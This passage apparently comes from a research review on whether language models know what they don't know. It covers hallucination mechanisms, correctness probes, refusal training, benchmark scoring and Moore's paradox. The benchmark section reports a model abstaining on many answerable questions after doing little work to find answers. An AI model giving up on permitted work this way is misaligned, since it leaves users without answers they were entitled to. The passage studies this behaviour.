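Questions about things that do not exist can also test the second kind of ignorance, because a model cannot have learned facts about them. *PhantomBench* found that models' behaviour on invented concepts is a good guide to their behaviour on rare real ones.

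Models seem to have an internal signal for such cases. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Then they applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once.

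Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of name. The best component for known names responded to LeBron James and the film "12 Angry Men", while the best one for unknown names responded to Wilson Brown, an invented player, and "20 Angry Men".

These components affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name component in the smallest Gemma 2 chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also refused a question about a famous player. Removing that component from the weights made refusals much rarer. Gemma normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name component. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Still, the model *uses* these components, as Herrmann and Levinstein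 require of a belief.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of components pushes the model to say it has too little information to answer. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-entity components suppress this default and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not suppress it, so the model declines. When the researchers activated the known-entity components themselves, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

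The mechanism can misfire because it responds to the name rather than to the particular fact the question asks for. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the name can still suppress the default refusal. Claude then makes up a plausible answer. This error, a false statement presented as fact, is called a hallucination. Familiarity with a name is a useful sign that a model knows something about the person, but a much weaker sign that it knows a particular fact, such as their mother's name.

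### When the model has learned something false

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Barack Obama to illustrate false associations. His name often appears near "Chicago", which helps a model with some questions about his life but can also lead it to say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. (The paper's example of a correct use, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong. He taught there and studied elsewhere, so people make this kind of error too.) By contrast, a model that says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is guessing, with no information about her to mislead it.

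The experiment used 12,293 questions from Wikidata, a public database, about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, completed sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The researchers sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person's name.

To do this, they blocked attention to the name. Attention is the step in which each layer uses the vectors of earlier tokens, so blocking it for the name kept information about the person from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

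Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of its errors, but the share was much higher for well-known people. Among the least popular people, measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. Among the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors.

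When a model recalls a fact about a person, early layers gather information about the name, middle layers pass it to the last token, and late layers extract the answer. Llama produced associated hallucinations in the same way. Some of this similarity follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, since they classed errors as associated if they relied on attention to the name. But they also corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which they had not used for sorting. This changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much less for unassociated hallucinations.

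The researchers then tested whether several signals could distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
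| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated hallucinations well. For associated ones, the answer's probability and the person's popularity were no better than guessing, and even the best probe reached only 0.69. Mistral's best probe showed a similar gap, scoring 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

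The evidence supports "mainly" but nothing stronger, because an AUROC of 0.69 still implies some information about truth. Sorting errors by their reliance on the name also made associated hallucinations harder to detect, since it removed one of the clues that reveal the other errors. Without this clue, little information about truth remains, at least in two small models answering four kinds of question.

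Asking the model about its confidence may not help much either. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to answer each of 750 trivia questions correctly, then asked again after showing them their own answers. AUROC rose only from 0.57 to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.66 to 0.70 for Claude. The models stayed highly confident in their hallucinated answers even after seeing them. Their confidence was also much less reliable when the questions were in Marathi, an Indian language, and concerned local events. Translating English questions into Marathi made little difference, so the problem seems to be missing local knowledge rather than the language itself.

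### Teaching a model to refuse

If a model's hidden states do not distinguish false associations from facts, it should be hard to train the model to refuse only the questions that elicit false associations. Cheang and colleagues tested this with refusal training, in which a model learns to decline questions it previously got wrong. They trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, and another to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated ones. Both copies also trained on 1,000 correct answers, which they were supposed to keep giving.

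On new questions, the first copy refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions that Llama had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse a question with a false association than one it could answer. The second copy was trained on associated hallucinations, yet it refused only 33% of the new questions that had led to them.

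The training was brief, so more of it might work better. But the contrast with 82% suggests that the kind of error also matters. A model can learn a general rule for cases where it recalls nothing, whereas each false association may need its own correction.

### Refusing without recognising ignorance

A model can also refuse to answer for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused to answer 147. All the refusals were in the category of questions about facts from after the model's training data ended. These questions nearly always mention a year, and the refusals nearly always began with a remark about the model's knowledge cutoff.

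The model gave 156 wrong answers to questions about earlier facts and never refused to answer one. By the measure used here, its negative introspection was 0% on the earlier facts and 37% on the later ones. It had apparently learned to react to recent dates more than to gaps in its knowledge.

Kazei argues that a model must represent an upcoming refusal but need not represent whether its answer is correct. The model computes its first word from the hidden state at the end of the question, so if that word begins a refusal, something in the hidden state must produce it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so Qwen can name a city without computing whether it is the right one.

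Probes gave some support to this argument. Kazei compared each probe with classifiers given only the question, because wording alone often predicts which questions a model will get wrong. The probe for whether Qwen would refuse or answer wrongly was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. The probe for correctness was at most 3 points better, which could be due to chance.

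Changing the hidden states showed that the refusal signal mainly controls the opening words of a reply. On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, a strong push towards refusal made 97% of the replies open like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. The opposite push turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. These results limit the first half of Kazei's argument, because a state that leads to "As of my knowledge cutoff" need not represent ignorance.

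The second half shows only that a model can lack a representation of correctness. Llama 3.2 3B seems to have one. Its correctness probe beat the question-only classifiers by about 25 points on one set of factual questions and 21 on another, and most of this advantage remained when Kazei left out the refusals. Kazei suggests that training may explain the difference, since Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. But Kazei did not separate associated from unassociated errors, so the probe may have detected whether Llama was recalling anything.

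The two models also differ in their default behaviour. Qwen answers unless something triggers a refusal, whereas Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, which fits the Claude pattern better. So not every language model has the known-entity mechanism.

### Why guessing pays

Even a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong may have learned to guess anyway. According to *Abstain-R1*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) theorise that this results from how models are scored. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model trained or selected on such scores will learn to guess.

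When a test penalises wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is likely enough to be right. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores zero. If the model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% if the penalty is three points.

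The imaginary model described earlier can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and it labels 570 of those and 280 of the other 400 as questions it can answer. If it answers everything, its accuracy is 60%. If it declines the 150 questions it labels as ones it cannot answer, its accuracy falls to 57%, so using its self-knowledge lowers its result on an accuracy test. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, the same change raises its score from 200 points to 290.

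This account explains why a model might guess even when it recognises that it probably does not know. It explains false associations less well, because a model that assigns a false answer a 95% chance of being right will give that answer even when errors lose three points.

### How current models do when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of hard factual questions updated in October 2026, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals and partial answers. This approximates the rate of illusions, but can understate it if the model declines questions it could have answered.

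| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

The approximate figures follow from the published ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score because it made far fewer wrong guesses. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

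A low hallucination rate can come from caution as well as from self-knowledge, since a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A high rate can also be partly reasonable. If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model that is 60% sure should answer, although it will be wrong 40% of the time.

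The net scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score just above zero. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. The improvement reflects both greater knowledge and fewer wrong guesses.

Models have also become good at noticing when the evidence is insufficient, though this sometimes makes them give up too early. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models to study changes in land using satellite images. It includes 12 questions that the available evidence cannot settle, and each model tries each question three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

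OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra also abstained in 43% of its attempts at answerable questions that involve recognising something in the images. It usually gave up after two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 28 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those correctly every time. Terra may have been right that it did not yet know the answers, but it had done little to find them.

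### How often axiom 5 holds

Axiom 5 does not hold universally for these models. The clearest counterexamples are questions that a model reliably gets wrong while claiming to know the answer, such as those Fu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B.

If we count every response that is not wrong as recognising ignorance, the rate of negative introspection on the same hard questions is about 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 96% for Gemini 4 Argon. A gap this large between leading models suggests that much of the failure comes from how developers train them to respond, though Argon may simply be more cautious.

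Every fallible reasoner has false beliefs, but these account for only some of the model's errors. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, 84% of Llama's wrong answers were unassociated hallucinations, in which the model had little or nothing to recall about the person. Llama was completing sentences and had not been told it could decline, so these answers were not claims to know. But an agent like Stalnaker's would recognise its ignorance in these cases, and Llama learned to refuse in most of them after training on only 1,000 examples. The other 16% of errors are harder to fix, and are most common on the subjects best covered in the model's training data.

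## Do a model's internal states contain knowledge that its reports leave out?

A model's internal states often contain some knowledge that its reports leave out. But much of what probes find in hidden states also appears in the model's output, for instance in the probabilities it gives to answers it does not choose. The rest is hard to interpret, because a probe can pick out right answers even if the model does not know which answers are right.

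### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe predicts whether an answer is right from the hidden states a model computes while reading or writing it. In October 2026, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, described an unusually simple one. They built it in five steps:

1. Collect answers. They took 50 multiple-choice science questions, each with one right answer and several wrong ones. Many other researchers have the model write its own answers.
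2. Label the answers. Here the benchmark already marks the right option. For answers in the model's own words, researchers compare each one with a reference answer, often using another model as the judge.
3. Record hidden states. They gave the model each question followed by one option and saved the last token's vector at one layer. They chose the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
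4. Fit a linear classifier. Most researchers use logistic regression to find the weights. Armstrong and colleagues simply took the average difference between right and wrong answers.
5. Test it on new questions. They scored every option and picked the highest. If they had reused the old questions, the probe could have done well by memorising their answers.

Let h(Q, A) be the hidden state for question Q with answer A, scaled to length 1. The method computes a difference dᵢ for each of the 50 questions, then combines them into a single direction δ:

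dᵢ = h(Qᵢ, right answer) − the average of h(Qᵢ, w) over the wrong answers w

δ = (d₁ + … + d₅₀) / ‖d₁ + … + d₅₀‖

score(Q, A) = δ · h(Q, A)

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a vector, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with right answers at (0.8, 0.6) and wrong ones at (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the wrong from the right gives (0.2, −0.2), which scaled to length 1 is about (0.71, −0.71). Right answers then score 0.14 and wrong ones −0.14.

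The direction's accuracy depends on what the researchers subtract from the right answers. When they subtracted the no-answer case, the resulting direction mostly detected whether any answer was present. With Gemma-2-2B, it identified the right option out of four only 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Subtracting wrong answers instead raised its accuracy to 66.5%.

### Why the baseline matters

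The probe outperformed the model's own probabilities by up to 32.0 percentage points on factual benchmarks and up to 51.8 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than their output reflects.

The comparison only partly supports this conclusion. It used cloze scoring, which measures how likely the model is to write each option after the question. The model never sees the options together, and an option can score badly just because its wording is unusual. A fairer baseline would show the model all the options, labeled with letters, and compare the probabilities it gives each letter. Asking this way might reveal some of the knowledge that appears hidden.

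The probe also did not help with answers that a model wrote itself. When the probe was used to select one of five answers to each trivia question, 35.3% of the selected answers were right, compared with 36.0% of the model's default answers. Selecting a right answer whenever the five included one would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues blame the format, since they had built the probe from short answers and the model wrote longer ones.

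### The case for hidden knowledge

Other studies had already compared probes with several output-based methods. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in models' free-form answers. They found that the most informative hidden state is the one at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, moving the probe there from the last token raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B.

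The table compares this probe with the best of the output-based methods. Those methods used token probabilities or P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true.

| Model | Task | Best output-based AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 |
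| Llama 3 8B | Trivia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A model could have information that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues therefore tested in *Inside-Out* (2025) whether a probe could rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong pairs that a scoring method ranks correctly. They say a model has hidden knowledge when a method that uses its hidden states ranks more pairs correctly than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

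One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, which seems to have misled Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Chance of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
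| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For all three models tested, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best output-based method across about 1,700 questions. The relative gain was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. Llama's gain was small because P(True) worked well for it, so Llama often rated right answers as correct even when it was unlikely to write them.

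For 9% of the questions, the models never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer they wrote. The probe could not have learned these facts from its training data, because the training and test questions had no names in common. A learned preference for answers the model was likely to write would not explain the result either, because the model never wrote these answers. The probe might have learned such a preference, since its right examples were the model's top choices and its wrong ones came from more random sampling.

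Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the answer with the highest output probability raised it to 22.3%.

### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can outperform any single output-based method and still add little when those methods are combined. Li, Ma and Wang (October 2026) tested this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* by first training an error predictor on five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its format, its text, the question, and a group of signals including token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added hidden states and measured how much the AUROC improved.

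In the recall task, models read descriptions of hacking techniques and software weaknesses and wrote the official identifier of each. In the other task, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task | Model | Output information | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
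| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states were better predictors on the recall task than on multiple choice, but they added far less on recall, partly because that task left little room for improvement. A recall answer counted as wrong only if it included an identifier that does not exist, and the same identifiers could appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. Hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for both models on recall, and 16% and 24% on multiple choice, so the difference between the tasks is smaller by this measure than in raw gains.

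The gain also depends on how much of the output the baseline includes. Llama often explained its choice. When Li and colleagues added the full text of its replies to the baseline, the multiple-choice gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387.

These tests measure what hidden states add for an outsider who has many labelled examples. A gain of zero would not mean that the model's replies contain all the knowledge in its hidden states, because a user normally sees one reply and no probabilities. For example, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

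However, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" already distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. "Yes" always scored higher, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger lead to count an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. The model's replies left out nearly everything it had worked out, but researchers could recover most of it without using hidden states. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the score difference.

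### Signals of an error

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal signals with its stated confidence. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers may have been associated hallucinations, which Cheang and colleagues found hard to distinguish from facts in hidden states.

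The probe used the hidden state at the line break after the answer, which Gemma computes before it processes the request to check the answer. The probe predicted Gemma's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of stated confidence, token probabilities and whether the answer was right. For wrong answers alone, the AUROC was 0.958 for the probe and 0.715 for the combination.

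These figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's later verdict on its answer, not how well the signal detects errors. They show that Gemma's stated confidence leaves out information that affects this verdict, but not that Gemma had recognised the errors in the wrong answers it accepted.

The 856 cases where Gemma replaced a wrong answer provide more direct evidence of unreported knowledge. The probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while Gemma's stated confidence and other outputs did no better than guessing. The hidden state therefore contained a little information about whether Gemma could correct itself.

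Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma uses the signal. They replaced the answer's tokens with average values that carried no information about it, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one layer brought back about 74% of that ability. Restoring the hidden states at two later positions had no effect, although a probe could read Gemma's verdict from those too.

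### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose a probe picks out the right answer to a question and the model's reply does not. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Unreported knowledge: the model knows the answer but does not report that it knows it. This violates axiom 4 if the inner K stands for probe-readable knowledge and the outer K for reports.
- No knowledge: the hidden states contain what is needed to work out the answer, but the probe does the working out.
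- A substitute: the probe has learned to detect something else that tends to accompany right answers, such as an easy question.

A probe may seem to find knowledge that a model lacks, for example in number comparison. Yuchi and colleagues (2026) report that a linear probe identified the larger of two numbers with over 90% accuracy, while the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. But if the hidden state represents the size of each number, a probe can subtract one from the other and check the sign. The model may have represented both numbers without comparing them. By axiom K, an ideal agent that knew both numbers would also know which was larger, but a language model may not.

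A model can know an answer and leave it out of a reply without violating axiom 4, which concerns whether the model recognises that it knows the answer. Gemma's most likely answer to the Volvo question was "BMW", so it failed to produce the right answer. But when asked about "Volvo Buses", it gave a 98% probability that this was true, so it did endorse the right answer, although it mistakenly gave "BMW Group" the same probability. Most of the studies above compare probes with answers or probabilities and never ask the model whether it knows.

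### Telling the explanations apart

Three kinds of test can help, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Test | Unreported knowledge | No knowledge | A substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the question alone | It does worse than the probe | It may also do worse | It may do as well as the probe |
| Use the probe on new tasks | It should work on similar tasks | It fails if the new task needs a different calculation | It fails where the substitute no longer accompanies right answers |
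| Change the signal in the hidden states | Behaviour that depends on the fact changes to match | Such behaviour does not change to match | Something else changes, or nothing does |

A classifier that sees only the question can show whether simpler cues predict the same result as a probe. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so it may explain some of the probe's success but not all. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder comparison, with probes trained on another model's hidden states.

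Researchers can also control for a question's difficulty by comparing two attempts at the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs its layers several times for each token. A probe read the model's internal states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. When one attempt at a puzzle succeeded and another failed, the probe scored the successful one higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 such pairs. However, a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text also contained much of the information.

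Testing a probe on new tasks helps to rule out narrow substitutes, but failure is harder to interpret than success. The direction that Armstrong and colleagues found on science questions did 11 to 27 points worse than cloze scoring at choosing sensible endings for sentences. The models might lack a signal for that task, or they might represent it differently. Kazei moved probes between three sets of factual questions. The probes for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while those for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. Llama's result makes a substitute specific to one dataset unlikely, but familiarity with a subject could help on all three.

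Changing the hidden states provides the strongest evidence of whether a model uses a signal in them, if researchers measure the right behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues showed that one such signal affects Gemma's verdict on its own answers. Kirin tried to improve answers by pushing hidden states in directions taken from probes, and every attempt failed. That counts against the idea that the model uses the signal the probes found, but the changes may have been too crude to improve the answers.

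If knowledge that a model does not report has no effect on its answer to a direct question, changing that knowledge may not affect the answer either, so researchers would have to look for its effects elsewhere. For the Volvo question, they could ask Gemma which country the maker of the B58 has its headquarters in. If Gemma answered "Sweden", and changing the signal made it answer "Germany", researchers would have good reason to think that Gemma knew who made the bus. They could then test axiom 4 directly by asking Gemma whether it knows the maker.

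## Do models describe their knowledge consistently across questions?

If Gemma said it knew who makes the Volvo B58, researchers could then ask whether it knows that it knows. Searches of recent papers found no experiment in which researchers asked a language model this second question. The nearest evidence shows that models often give conflicting answers to closely related questions, even when they can correctly explain why such answers conflict.

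### Three questions in three conversations

The most direct test would ask a model three questions:

- What is the capital of Burkina Faso?
- Do you know the capital of Burkina Faso?
- Do you know that you know the capital of Burkina Faso?

Researchers would need to ask each question in a separate conversation, because a model that can see its earlier replies can make the later ones match. They would also ask each question in several wordings and collect several replies to each wording.

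The experiments described so far use only the first two questions. The third question tests axiom 4 one level up. It checks whether a model that knows that it knows something also recognises this. An agent that satisfies the axiom passes at every level. If Williamson is right, a reasoner eventually fails at some level, and fails soonest on answers it only just knows.

To see how scoring would work, take the imaginary model that can answer 600 of 1,000 questions. It says that it knows the answer to 570 of these, and also to 280 of the 400 it gets wrong. Suppose it replies to the third question like this:

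| Replies to the first two questions | Number of questions | "Yes, I know that I know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, says it knows | 570 | 513 (90%) |
| Wrong answer, says it knows | 280 | 252 (90%) |
| Says it does not know | 150 | 15 (10%) |

The model passes in 513 of the 570 cases where it correctly claimed to know, but it says yes just as often when its claim to know was false, so the third reply mostly repeats the second. Repetition is hard to interpret by itself because an ideal S5 agent would also repeat itself, since KKp is equivalent to Kp for such an agent. However, an ideal agent would never have made the 280 false claims.

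Testing axiom 5 requires a different third question, "Do you know that you don't know the capital?" A single question for both axioms, such as "Do you know whether you know the capital?", wouldn't distinguish an agent that satisfies them from a model that agrees with everything, because each would answer yes every time.

### What could distort the results

Some mismatches would be due to chance. Suppose a model's usual replies to the three questions always agree, but it gives its usual reply to each question only 95% of the time. All three replies will be the usual ones in 86% of cases, so asking each question once would show many apparent violations. Researchers can reduce this noise by taking the majority of several replies, and can estimate how much remains by asking identical questions twice.

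A model may also answer yes because it tends to agree. To check for this, researchers can add a reversed question, such as "Are you unsure whether you know the capital?", and count how often the model answers yes to both.

The wording of the third question is also a problem, because in everyday English "I know that I know" usually just means "I'm quite certain". A model that answers no might be expressing only a little doubt about the city. Researchers could avoid the phrase by asking the model how it would answer the second question, but that would make the experiment a test of self-prediction.

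Finally, the model may answer an easier question than the one it was asked. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected confidence judgments from 20 leading models and found that reasoning models, when asked how confident they were about a math problem, tried to solve it first. Trying a question is a good way to find out whether one can answer it, but if a model does this at every level, it is answering the same question all three times.

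### Moore's paradox

Suppose a model says in one conversation that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, and in another that it doesn't know the capital. Together, its replies amount to "The capital is Ouagadougou, but I don't know that it is", which nobody could sensibly say.

The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942, usually in the form "p, but I don't believe that p". They are puzzling because they can be true. It may be raining while someone indoors does not believe that it is. Anyone else can point this out, but that person cannot sensibly say it, at least not about the present.

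Epistemic logic can explain why nobody should *believe* such a sentence. Suppose an agent believes it, so that B(p ∧ ¬Bp), where ∧ means "and".

1. Whoever believes "p and q" believes p and believes q. The agent therefore believes p (Bp), and it believes that it does not believe p (B¬Bp).
2. By axiom 4 for belief, since the agent believes p, it believes that it believes p (BBp).
3. The agent now believes both that it believes p and that it does not. Axiom D, which requires consistent beliefs, rules this out.

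So an agent with consistent beliefs and positive introspection of belief never has a Moorean belief. Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, shows that the reverse does not hold, which means researchers cannot confirm positive introspection by finding no Moorean beliefs. A weaker principle is enough to rule out Moorean beliefs, namely that whoever believes that they do not believe something is right (B¬Bp → ¬Bp). With this principle, B¬Bp in step 1 implies ¬Bp, which contradicts Bp. An agent can satisfy the weaker principle and still violate axiom 4.

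Axiom D alone does not exclude Moorean beliefs, in which an agent believes p and also believes that it does not believe p. Suppose that the only arrow from w1 goes to w2, the only arrow from w2 goes to w3, and w3 has an arrow to itself, with p true at w2 and false at w3. At w1 the agent believes p, because p is true at w2. It also believes that it does not believe p, because the only arrow from w2 goes to w3, where p is false. Adding negative introspection to axiom D does not exclude Moorean beliefs either.

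Rieger concludes that introspection has little to do with what is wrong with a Moorean belief. Holding the belief makes its second half false, so anyone who holds it is mistaken. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, discuss the version for knowledge, "p is true but you do not know p". This can be true, but the person addressed can never know it. That impossibility follows from axiom T without either introspection axiom, as in the Church–Fitch theorem.

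### Do models recognise the absurdity?

The first test of Moore's paradox in language models appeared in October 2026. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences by a fictional speaker called Robin and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Eleven of the models were open-weight ones from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Each of 200 propositions appeared in three sentences, such as:

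- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

All the models except Haiku with reasoning turned on accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank the three types in the same order.

A model might have memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the sentences and added other material in the middle, but no family of models accepted the new versions more often than the originals. They also kept the sentence but changed the situation to one where it makes sense. A teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet aloud and comment on it. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," then adds, "but I don't believe that." Robin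 can sensibly say this because reading a sentence aloud does not commit the reader to it.

| Sentence | Rise in acceptance, with reasoning | Rise in acceptance, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half read aloud | 53 points | 40 points |
| Coherent | 6 points | 15 points |
| Moorean, but not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 points | 10 points |

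The last two rows are controls. The classroom setting alone did little to make a sentence acceptable, so the models were mostly responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

The models might get these answers by reasoning about what Robin must believe, or by recalling what philosophers have written about such sentences. To find out which, the researchers asked each model to play two roles. As a speaker, it rated how likely Robin was to say the Moorean sentence, or one of three alternatives, in each of 12 situations. As a listener, it rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation, given what she said. A listener who reasons about the speaker should consider only situations where the speaker would use the sentence.

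Most models failed this test. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most models predicted that she would say it is not safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". As listeners, the same models judged that this sentence might well come from someone in her position. Without reasoning, models as listeners accepted 2% to 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the family. With reasoning, they accepted 27% to 58%.

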